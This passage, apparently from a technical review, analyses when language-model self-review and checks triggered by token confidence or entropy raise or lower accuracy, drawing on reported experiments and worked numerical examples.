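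*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and shows how steeply it gets stricter as accuracy rises. At 75% accuracy, a review must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the factor is 19, so a review that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The second attempt would break even at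 an initial error rate of about 41% for Llama, which first got only 16% of the problems wrong, and about 7% for Mistral, which first got 65% wrong.

What a model sees during a review can also greatly increase the damage. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when working alone and 100 when it also received material from another model.

Reitich also reanalyses an earlier test in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school word problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The totals don't show how many of the nine it corrected. When the researchers let it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, the score rose to 195.

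### Repeated reviews

If both rates stay constant, repeated reviews move accuracy towards ECR/(ECR + EIR), whatever the starting accuracy. For example, a review that corrects 18% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones moves accuracy towards 90%. A model that starts at 80% rises to 82% after one round, while one that starts at 95% falls to 94%, then to 93.2%. The error rate approaches 10%, which is also the checking threshold for this review when c is zero.

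Letting the model decide which answers to revise doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models revised an answer only when their own verification rejected it. They were poor at recognising their correct answers, and over several rounds they broke more answers than they fixed.

Liu and Meng tested repeated reviews with seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change for o4-mini. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that didn't lose accuracy all had an EIR below 0.5%.

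That figure depends on the model's accuracy, so it isn't a general limit. With an ECR of 10%, the condition requires an EIR below 0.53% at 95% accuracy, but only below 10% at 50% accuracy. A limit near 0.5% is roughly what one would expect for capable models on fairly easy questions.

Liu and Meng also lowered the damage with a prompt that asked the model to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The gain is tiny because preventing new errors doesn't correct existing ones. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

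Newer methods do better on both rates. *AMTFV* (2026) tests a check that uses mathematical tools against two versions of an earlier method called ProgCo, on seven models with 170 problems per model. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) includes results for Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. *BiVerify* (2026) combines forward and backward verification of a solution. The break-even error rates below follow from the other two columns, and the BiVerify percentages follow from its counts of 261 corrected answers and 22 spoiled ones.

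| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | 28% |
| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% | 26% |
| Self-Refine | 17.3% | 4.5% | 21% |
| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% | 13% |
| BiVerify | about 40% | about 4% | 9% |

The models and problems differ between papers, so the ranking is only rough. The Self-Refine and BiVerify tests also started with more than half of the answers wrong, so reviewing every answer could easily raise accuracy. If the rates of repairing and breaking answers stayed the same for a model that is 95% accurate, even BiVerify would lower its accuracy. The first two checks produced 84.6% of BiVerify's improvement.

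### Detecting an error and repairing it

A check can miss an error, or detect one that the model then fails to correct. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates these two failures. It defines the repair gain as the chance that the check detects a wrong claim, multiplied by the chance that the model then corrects it. The damage is the chance that the check reports an error in a right claim, multiplied by the chance that the model then makes the claim wrong. On questions about molecular formulas, 22% of the model's claims were wrong, the check detected 82% of those, and the model corrected 97% of the errors detected. There was almost no damage, so the error rate should fall to 4.5%, and the observed rate was about 4%.

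The multiplication applies only if the model revises an answer only after the check reports an error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2025), a version of Claude recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers when asked to judge them, but corrected 43 when asked to try again. A model can correct an error by solving the problem a second time, without identifying the mistake.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured detection and repair in ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents attempted 89 tasks three times each. For every attempt, three judge models voted on the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, which the agent never saw. The judges agreed with all the labels 77% to 87% of the time on 20 attempts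 whose labels people had checked.

In one attempt, GLM-5.2 had to complete a computer-checked proof that the order of addition doesn't matter. Its first version looked finished, but the proof checker rejected one line. GLM-5.2 replaced that line, ran the checker again and got a valid proof.

The agents ran some check of this kind on 99.5% of their complete solutions, although their instructions did not ask for one. The first round of checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those errors. Checks that reported an error were right 92.7% of the time, but when a check reported none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

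This last figure is low mainly because so many of the first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 solutions by GPT-5.5, about 51 are wrong and 49 right. The first round of checks passes about 25 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, so 25 of the 70 that pass are wrong. A pass lowers the probability of error from 51% to 36%, which may well still be above the checking threshold. In that case, the agent should try a different kind of check if one is available.

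The detection rate understates the agents' ability to correct their errors because it covers only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 repaired about 19 of the 51 wrong solutions after its first checks exposed an error, but its total number of correct solutions rose by 29. At least ten repairs must have come from later work on solutions in which the first round had found no error. Across all ten agents, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one.

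### Rechecks after the right answer

Besides counting the rechecks that only confirm an earlier result, Long and colleagues tested what happens when a model does fewer rechecks. They collected past rechecks by the same model and recorded whether each had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, a program looked up similar cases and, if most of them had found no error, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. This result is much better evidence of wasted checking than the share of rechecks that confirm an earlier result, because it shows what happens without the checks.

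Further checking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, looked for such cases by asking a model for a provisional answer after every step. They counted a problem as solved once the model was confident and very likely to give the known correct answer. On two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in attempts that ended with a correct answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 4,354 tokens to solve a problem and another 1,511 afterwards.

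In 8.1% of the attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the model had already reached the right one. The model answered 46% of the problems correctly, so it found the right answer and then lost it in about 4% of all attempts, or roughly 9% of the attempts in which it found the answer. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because in about a tenth of attempts the measure registered a solution earlier than a larger model did. Training the model against unnecessary checks reduced the 8.1% to 2.65%. Wu and colleagues also observed the problem in the larger Qwen3-32B.

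### Stronger models

Theron's four models are small and, unlike most current systems, weren't trained to reason at length, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much damage a much stronger model would do to right steps or how often it would repair wrong ones.

Among the terminal agents, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 repaired 68–76% of the errors that their first checks exposed, compared with 24–55% for six Qwen models, most of which were much weaker at the tasks. But the stronger four exposed errors in only 49–58% of their wrong solutions, compared with 63–72% for the Qwen models. A likely reason is that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones they do make are harder to find.

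*The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper on choosing between a model's own answers, also found that models are worse at judging answers than at producing them. GPT-5.4-mini gave at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of 86 AIME problems, but picked out a correct one on only 41.9%. The paper reports that this gap widens as models become more capable. Choosing between finished answers differs from checking a step, but both require a model to recognise its own errors.

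GPT-5 lost accuracy when it reviewed its answers in Liu and Meng's tests, while GPT-5.5 gained 29 points after its first complete solution in the tests by Luo and colleagues. About half of GPT-5.5's first solutions were wrong, so it had far more errors to repair than GPT-5. It could also run its programs and see the results, whereas a model that only rereads its answer gets no new evidence. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available.

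As models improve, reviewing every answer becomes harder to justify on problems they already solve well. At 98% accuracy, a review has to correct wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If a trigger selects only a small group of answers with a 30% error rate, the required ratio falls to 2.3, because the review leaves nearly all of the right answers alone.

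## Why a fixed cut-off on token confidence lets errors through

A trigger that checks only the steps with a token confidence below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9, will always miss some wrong steps. Some of these misses are acceptable, because checking every step would do more harm than good. The rest are avoidable, and happen because the trigger uses token confidence in place of the probability of error and keeps the same cut-off when the task, the model or the stakes change.

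### How expected a word is

Token confidence measures how probable each word was given the text before it, so it can be high for a false statement and low for a true one.

Token confidence falls when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability when either would be a correct answer. If a model gives "computer" 0.50 and "PC" 0.46, it puts 96% of its probability on the same device, but whichever word it writes scores about 0.5. A cut-off of 0.9 then triggers a check of an answer that is probably right.

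A model can also be uncertain about what to mention next. Token probabilities combine this with uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the fact itself, which *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats separately. A model writing a biography might split its probability between giving a birthplace and giving a field of study, and both could be correct. If it splits its probability between painting, acting and sculpture as the field of study, it may well be about to make a factual mistake.

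In written reasoning, much of the hesitation concerns connectives such as "so" and "wait". Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into exact parts:

H = H(connective or content) + s·H(which connective) + (1 − s)·H(which content),

where s is the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting. They give an example with two positions. At the first, the model may or may not write a connective, but the content that follows is nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.12 bits. At the second, the model is in the middle of a calculation and the content has an entropy of 1.93 bits, about 16 times as much. Total entropy is nevertheless higher at the first position.

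For example, if a connective has a probability of 0.5 at the first position, split evenly among ten connectives, the three parts of the formula are 1, 1.66 and 0.06 bits, for a total of 2.72. If a connective has a probability of 0.02 at the second position, and only one connective is possible, the total is 2.04 bits. A trigger based on entropy would check the first position before the second, although a wrong number is more likely at the second.

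This matters in practice, though not at every uncertain position. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in models trained on mathematics or on the output of stronger reasoning models, 26–41% of the tokens in the top fifth by entropy were connectives or formatting. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped plan the solution, and that many changed the phrasing or calculation but not the line of reasoning. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy, and most of the high-entropy tokens were transition words. A step's average entropy therefore depends partly on how many transition words it contains.

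The choice between connectives such as "wait" and "so" can change the solution a model reaches. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried about 1.2 bits of information about the next content word. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no agreement on whether high-entropy tokens mark real decisions or mere uncertainty.

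An earlier mistake can raise token confidence, because a later line that agrees with the mistake can be very probable. A confidence cut-off is therefore most likely to catch an error at the step where it begins, and may have almost no chance of catching it afterwards.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong answers already in a conversation affect later ones. In mathematics and programming tasks, they inserted the model's most common mistake, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated the mistake, and performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming. It fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The experiments concern whole answers rather than steps within one solution, but the mechanism is the same. A model that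 keeps repeating a wrong answer must be giving it a high probability.

### A score that averages zero whatever the truth

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, make a more general argument against monitoring token probabilities. They consider a monitor that compares the log-probability of each written token with the average for its position. The difference is

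D = log p(w) + H,

where p(w) is the probability of the written token w and H is the entropy. The monitor adds up these differences and raises an alarm when the sum leaves a band around zero.

D averages zero because the model draws each token w with probability p(w). The average of log p(w) is therefore Σ p(w) log p(w), which equals −H, where H is the entropy, so the average of D is −H + H = 0.

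The four possible next words after "So long and thanks for" have D values of +0.57 bits ("all"), +0.15 ("the"), −0.99 ("your") and −1.89 ("that"). These values sum to zero when weighted by the words' probabilities. The same holds after any text, including text that contains a mistake, because the calculation uses only the model's own probabilities.

D is also close to zero whenever the model is very confident. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and the only alternative 0.02, D is 0.11 bits when it writes the more likely token, whether that token is right or wrong.

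Ettifouri and colleagues tested the monitor on synthetic streams of token probabilities, with 100 of each type. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams, which had varied tokens and moderate entropy, but on only 42% of the confident loops, in which the same text repeats with probabilities near 1. If healthy streams and loops were equally common, an alarm would lower the probability of a loop from 50% to 40%.

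Part of the 63% probably arises because the monitor tests the sum repeatedly, while the band limits false alarms only at a single point chosen in advance. The comparison also favours the replacement that Ettifouri and colleagues propose, which checks for repeated text and caught every loop with no alarms on healthy streams. They describe the test as a check of the mechanism rather than a benchmark.

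The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that token probabilities are unrelated to error. Suppose a model gives 48 a probability of 0.7 and 50 a probability of 0.3, and 48 is right. D is +0.37 bits when the model writes 48 and −0.86 bits when it writes 50. Weighted by these probabilities, D averages zero, but it is still higher for the right answer than for the wrong one. If 50 were right, the two values would be the same, but the wrong answer would have the higher one. Whether D helps to find errors therefore depends on how often the model's preferred token is right, which the proof doesn't establish.

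The usual trigger also compares log p(w) with a fixed level without adding the entropy H, so its average score varies from step to step. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that, for long text that a model samples from its own distribution, the average log-probability settles close to minus the average entropy. The token confidence of a long step therefore mostly measures how spread out the model's predictions were. Adding H to log p(w) removes this part of the score and leaves only the random variation from which tokens were sampled.

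Some evidence suggests that the removed part is informative. *ERR+* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and found that entropy fell more sharply in the correct ones. In one AIME example, entropy fell after an exploratory phase in the correct solution but stayed high throughout the incorrect one. Because this pattern is over whole solutions, it may not show which step went wrong, but it does mean a trigger based on token confidence can do better than chance.

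Loops are also quite different from ordinary wrong steps. Ettifouri and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 100 school word problems, and only one solution had a severe loop. The model more often reached the token limit without finishing, which happened in 49% of the incorrect solutions and 6% of the correct ones. We therefore can't use the 42% detection rate for loops to estimate the rate for mistakes like the one about the car. The calculation for a single confident token still applies, since D is near zero for a false statement written at 0.98 confidence, just as it is in a loop.

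### Counting the errors above the cut-off

A fixed cut-off can miss errors even when confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose such scores are 0.98 for 900 of 1,000 steps and 0.70 for the other 100. The first group contains 18 expected errors and the second contains 30. With a cut-off of 0.9, the model checks only the second group, so it misses 18 of the 48 expected errors, or 37.5%.

If the model becomes more confident and its score stays calibrated, the cut-off misses a larger share of the errors. For example, 980 steps at 0.98 produce 19.6 expected errors, and 20 steps at 0.70 produce 6. The cut-off now misses 19.6 of 25.6 errors, or 77%, even though the model makes only about half as many errors as before and the trigger is no worse. We should expect a high share of missed errors with a good model, because most of its steps score high and even a low error rate among them adds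 up.

Whether the trigger should have caught these errors depends on what checking would do. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps comes from a separate problem, and the check is the one from the earlier example, with a repair gain of 0.30, damage of 0.05 and a penalty equivalent to 0.02 correct answers per check. Checking the 900 steps at 0.98 would, on average, repair 5.4 answers and spoil 44.1. With a further 18 in penalties, the net loss would be equivalent to 56.7 correct answers. Checking the 100 steps at 0.70 would give a net gain of 3.5.

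The optimal rule therefore misses the same 18 errors. Each step in their group has a 2% probability of error, far below the checking threshold of 20%, and the score does not distinguish the 18 errors from the other 882 steps. Finding one would take about 50 checks on average, compared with about three in the group at 0.70.

### Errors that other evidence would reveal

Now suppose that something other than token confidence distinguishes the wrong steps. Of the 900 steps, 40 take the plain average of two rates, as in the car problem, and 16 of these are wrong. The other 860 contain the remaining two errors. Token confidence is still perfectly calibrated, since still 18 of the 900 steps are wrong, but the probability of error is 40% for the steps that average two rates and about 0.2% for the rest.

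Checking only those 40 steps gives a net gain worth 2.8 correct answers. The cut-off skips these steps because they score 0.98, so it misses 16 errors that a rule based on the step's text would have checked. The other two errors are still not worth looking for.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) define "grouping loss" as the loss that arises when a score gives the same value to cases with different true probabilities. For example, a calibrated cancer test might assign a 60% risk to a group of patients in which everyone in one half has cancer, but only 20% of the other half does. The score matches the group's average risk but not the risk in either half. They found grouping loss in existing vision and language models, especially on data that differed from the training data.

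Even a small grouping loss can matter a lot for checking. The squared gap between the score's error probability of 2% and the true one averages only 0.007 across the 900 steps, because it is close to zero for 860 of them. Nearly all the group's errors are in the other 40 steps, but a developer who looked only at the average would think the score was nearly perfect.

Researchers studied confident mistakes in classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, long before language models wrote out their reasoning. In 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost called these mistakes "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence mistakes "known unknowns". In a game called Beat the Machine, they paid people to find web pages that fooled a hate-speech classifier, and paid more when the classifier was confident in its wrong answer.

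Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated much of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They describe a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It can separate the training pictures by colour alone, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Their method groups cases with similar features and confidence, gets the true labels of a few cases from each group, and samples more from groups where it finds mistakes. This works only if the mistakes cluster and the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) extends this line of work to classifiers built on language models.

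Researchers usually defined an unknown unknown as any mistake above a chosen level of confidence, often 0.65. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that a well-calibrated classifier is wrong in 35% of cases at that level, so finding those mistakes reveals nothing new. They look instead for places where mistakes are more common than the confidence implies. The steps that average two rates fit this description, since they contain 16 errors and the score implies 0.8. The remaining 860 steps contain two errors, fewer than the 17 or so that the score implies.

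The same test applies to a trigger. A trigger should be judged by how many of the errors above the cut-off belong to a recognisable group whose probability of error exceeds the checking threshold. The total number of errors above the cut-off is a poor measure of the trigger's quality.

### When a cut-off is the best rule

A fixed cut-off on token confidence can still be optimal. Suppose confidence is the only evidence available, and the probability of error never rises as confidence rises. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds the checking threshold, so it is worthwhile at every confidence below some level and at none above it. The best rule is therefore to check whenever confidence is below that level. Confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, since the level can be set from past results.

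Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, study a small model that can pass a question to a larger one. They prove that under a condition they call "monotone risk", no other rule based on the confidence score can do better than a cut-off.

Their rule matches the checking threshold. If the larger model is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the question, it corrects 90% of the small model's wrong answers and makes 10% of its right ones wrong. Then b + h = 1 and the threshold is c + 0.10. If c is 0.02, the small model should pass a question to the larger one whenever its own probability of error exceeds 12%, which means a confidence cut-off of 0.88 if its confidence is calibrated.

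A fixed cut-off can work well. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Charalampakos and colleagues used a single cut-off on the average log-probability of the answer to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. The average similarity to the reference answers was 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the small model alone and 0.65 for the larger one, and the method used 27% less computation than running the larger model on every question. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) also notes that simple confidence cut-offs often do about as well as more complicated methods.

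The defence fails if the probability of error doesn't always fall as confidence rises. Suppose it is 30% at low confidence, 5% at medium confidence and 25% at very high confidence, perhaps because the model has learned some false rules thoroughly. With an error threshold of 20%, the best rule checks the low and very high confidence groups. If each group has 100 steps, the net gain is 5.25 correct answers in the running example. The best confidence cut-off checks only the low group, for a gain of 3.5, because a cut-off high enough to include the very high group would also include the medium one.

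In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found signs that the link between token confidence and correctness can reverse when a model reasons in writing. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning and fitted a formula that predicts correct answers from six signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. Althoubi suggests that the model has already committed to an answer while reasoning, so a high probability on the answer token shows only how firm that commitment is.

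These weights are weaker evidence than they look. Each one measures what the log-probability adds to the other five signals, so a negative weight doesn't prove that more confident answers are more often wrong. The sign also didn't change in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the weight was negative with and without reasoning. The entropy of the answer tokens provides more direct evidence. Within a single model, its AUROC for identifying correct answers ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones, so flagging high-entropy answers for checking would have caught fewer errors than flagging the same number at random.

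Even if the probability of error falls steadily as confidence rises, a fixed cut-off can work poorly when some errors are harder to repair than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence cut-off for passing cases to a second model is optimal when the second model would help more on cases where the first is less confident. This condition fails when the second model is a specialist that is reliable on only some kinds of question. It also fails when some questions have no reliably correct answer, because the first model has low confidence on them and the second can't do any better.

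A program that checks arithmetic is a specialized checker of this kind. Suppose a model chooses a method with a calibrated confidence of 0.60 and does a calculation with a calibrated confidence of 0.75. The program's repair gain is 0.02 for the method and 0.60 for the calculation. For both steps, the damage is 0.05 and the penalty for running the check is 0.02. Checking the method lowers the expected result by 4.2 percentage points, while checking the calculation raises it by 9.25. The trigger should therefore check the calculation and skip the method, but a single cut-off can't do this, because any cut-off high enough to check a step at 0.75 also checks one at 0.60.

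### Why the right level changes

For a calibrated score, the right cut-off is one minus the checking threshold, or

(b − c)/(b + h).

The table gives this level for checks discussed earlier. Its last two rows use Theron's measurements of models told to re-examine their reasoning, and leave out the computation this takes.

| Situation | Right cut-off |
|---|---|
| Running example (b = 0.30, h = 0.05, c = 0.02) | 0.80 |
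| Same check, cost raised to 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Same check, cost negligible next to the value of the answer | 0.86 |
| Same check, no damage, c = 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4, told to re-examine | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B, told to re-examine | 0.19 |

A cut-off of 0.9 is too high in every row except the fourth. In the running example, it triggers checks of steps with a 10% to 20% probability of error, and each of these checks has an expected loss. For Mistral-7B, it would trigger many harmful checks even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

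Different kinds of question can need different cut-offs. Charalampakos and colleagues study a program that sorts text into categories and passes some texts to a larger model. They prove that, if the larger model is always right, the best cut-offs make the probability of error at the cut-off the same for every category, except those that should always or never go to the larger model. If a 12% chance of error corresponds to a confidence of 0.8 in algebra and 0.95 in geometry, a 12% error threshold requires those two cut-offs. Using 0.8 for both would let through geometry steps that need checking, and using 0.95 for both would cause unnecessary checks in algebra.

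The value of passing a question to a larger model also varies by task. In one pair of models, the larger did much worse than the smaller on a translation task, with an average similarity to the reference translations of 0.32 compared with 0.62. The best policy was never to use the larger model, however low the smaller one's confidence was.

The format of a step can change its token confidence even when the reasoning stays the same. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that tokens with low entropy are often word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions. Suppose a step contains two doubtful tokens at 0.5 and eight routine ones at 0.99. Its token confidence is 0.86, so a cut-off of 0.9 triggers a check. With 18 routine tokens instead of eight, perhaps because the step writes out a longer formula, token confidence rises to 0.92 and the check doesn't happen, even though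 the two doubtful tokens are still at 0.5.

Changing the temperature has a similar effect if the program computes confidence from the adjusted probabilities. At a low enough temperature, the confidence of a word that would have triggered a check can rise above the cut-off, even though the model itself has not changed.

When a score is moved to a different model, its ranking can stay fairly good while the cut-off becomes wrong. Althoubi fitted the six-signal formula on one family of models and applied it to others. In five of the six transfers, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the 0.82–0.87 that each family reached with its own formula. But on Olmo-3, the formula fitted on Gemma-3 gave an average gap of 0.343 between predicted and observed accuracy, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own formula. A developer who tested only the ranking would conclude that the old cut-off still worked.

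The monitor that Ettifouri and colleagues built to replace the log-probability score had a similar problem. It combines uncertainty and repetition into one score and raises an alarm when that score stays above a baseline. They first set the baseline at 0.15, but even healthy solutions averaged 0.23, so the monitor flagged 93–95% of all solutions. They then used correct solutions from the same model to reset the baseline to 0.41. With the new baseline, 61% of the alarms on the compressed version were for solutions that failed, compared with an overall failure rate of 38%. The monitor still missed more than half of the failures and flagged about 20% of the good solutions, four times the intended rate.

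## How confident models are when they go wrong: the measurements

A cut-off on token confidence helps only if wrong steps tend to score lower than right ones. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers define confidence differently and measure it over different pieces of text.

### Token confidence at wrong steps

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, scored individual steps, the level at which a trigger has to work. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and MoreHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, labelled each step as right or wrong.

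The table gives the AUROC of two scores, token confidence and average entropy, with low entropy counting as high confidence. The first two columns of figures show the range across the three sets of problems. The last two cover MoreHopQA only and leave out every wrong step after the first in each solution.

| Model | Token confidence | Entropy | Token confidence, first errors | Entropy, first errors |
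|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40–0.51 | 0.41–0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.25–0.41 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.32–0.39 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Token confidence did worse than chance in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. At an AUROC of 0.25, a wrong step has higher token confidence than a correct one three times out of four, so checking the least confident steps would probably catch fewer errors than checking steps at random. Later steps that agree with an earlier mistake can't explain all of this, because DeepSeek's AUROC was still only 0.30 for first errors.

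Entropy did better than token confidence, and the gap between them is puzzling. The models sampled at a temperature of 1, so token confidence in a long step should mostly reflect entropy, and the two scores should rank long steps in much the same order. The scores can differ more on short steps, but some detail of the calculation may also be responsible for the gap. The models wrote their reasoning as fields of a Python object, which adds many routine tokens, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary text.

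If token confidence really is reversed in some models, a trigger could still use it by checking the most confident steps.

### Confident steps in failed attempts

*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger of this kind. A small model writes most of the reasoning, and a larger model rewrites any step that is overconfident, meaning that more than 85% of its tokens are confident. A token counts as confident if its perplexity (one divided by its probability) is below 1.05, which corresponds to a probability above about 0.95.

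The evidence comes from 160 attempts by small models at ten competition problems, chosen because small models did much worse on them than large ones. Of these attempts, 93 contained clearly wrong steps, and 88 of those 93 (94.6%) also contained overconfident steps. Only 38.1% of all steps were overconfident.

These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of steps. If confidence were unrelated to error, and each step had an independent 38.1% chance of being overconfident, an attempt of six steps would contain at least one overconfident step 94% of the time. In the tests of the finished system, the first 20 steps made up about 8% of the total, so a typical attempt had around 240 steps. At that length, nearly every attempt would contain an overconfident step, whether or not it went wrong.

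Five of the flawed attempts contained no such step, which suggests that the 94.6% covers only the wrong steps in each attempt. That would be better evidence, but an attempt with several wrong steps has several chances to count. With three wrong steps per attempt, a rate of 62% per step would produce the 94.6%.

A fair comparison would take the first wrong step of each flawed attempt and measure what share were overconfident. It would then measure the same share among correct steps at similar positions and with similar content. Content matters because a step that copies numbers or writes out a formula has many predictable tokens. The problems should also be a representative sample.

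The answer determines whether the score is useful as a trigger. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong. If 94.6% of wrong steps were overconfident, compared with 38.1% of all steps, an overconfident step would have a 12% probability of error and any other step about 0.4%. If only 38.1% of wrong steps were overconfident, both probabilities would be 5%, and the score would not help identify errors.

The trigger's performance doesn't settle the question either. On AIME 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested three settings of a confidence rule that passes steps from a small DeepSeek model to the larger QwQ-32B. Accuracy was 26.3% when the rule passed on 11% of steps, 29.6% at 26% and 30.0% at 39%. But accuracy should rise whenever a better model writes more of the solution, and they didn't compare the rule with passing on the same number of steps at random.

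The system also has a rule for doubt: when the small model writes words such as "wait" or "maybe" in several steps in a row, the larger model writes the next step. This rule applied to fewer than 5% of steps and raised accuracy from 23.3% to 29.6%. That gain was larger than the one from extending the confidence rule from 11% to 26% of steps. Visible hesitation was therefore the more efficient signal, even though the system was designed around confident errors. Zhao and colleagues describe the link between overconfidence and error as poorly understood.

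### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

A model can also be unsure at first, settle on a wrong approach, and then write the rest with confidence. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tested for this pattern by measuring which part of an attempt best predicts a wrong final answer. At every token they computed five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and the maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens, over several longer openings up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole attempt. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict failure from these ten numbers.

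For some combinations of model and dataset, the classifier did best with an early part of the text and got worse as it read more. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern "committed failure" and the best stopping place the "commitment point". For other combinations, the classifier kept improving until the end, which they call "persistent uncertainty". Their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations, which covered mathematics, science and programming and models from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

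Averaging entropy over more text can make it a worse predictor of failure. In a made-up example, a failed attempt has an average entropy of 1 bit over its first 256 tokens and 0.10 bits over the next 1,792, while a successful one has 0.5 bits and then 0.15. The gap is 0.5 bits over the first 256 tokens but only 0.02 bits over the whole text, because the failed attempt is more confident in the later part. A trigger with a fixed cut-off would have to fire in the opening, when there may be little reasoning to check.

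The count of 20 out of 23 combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. The best of several openings will sometimes beat the full text by chance, which makes finding a commitment point more likely. Thoria and colleagues also excluded combinations with extreme failure rates where the classifier performed close to chance, so the count doesn't measure how often token uncertainty is useless for predicting failure. Each label describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, so a "committed" combination may well include many failures in which the model stayed unsure throughout.

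### Confidence in a trial answer

A rule that ends the reasoning and gives the current answer whenever the model is confident in it can lead to the same kind of error, because the reasoning ends too early when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

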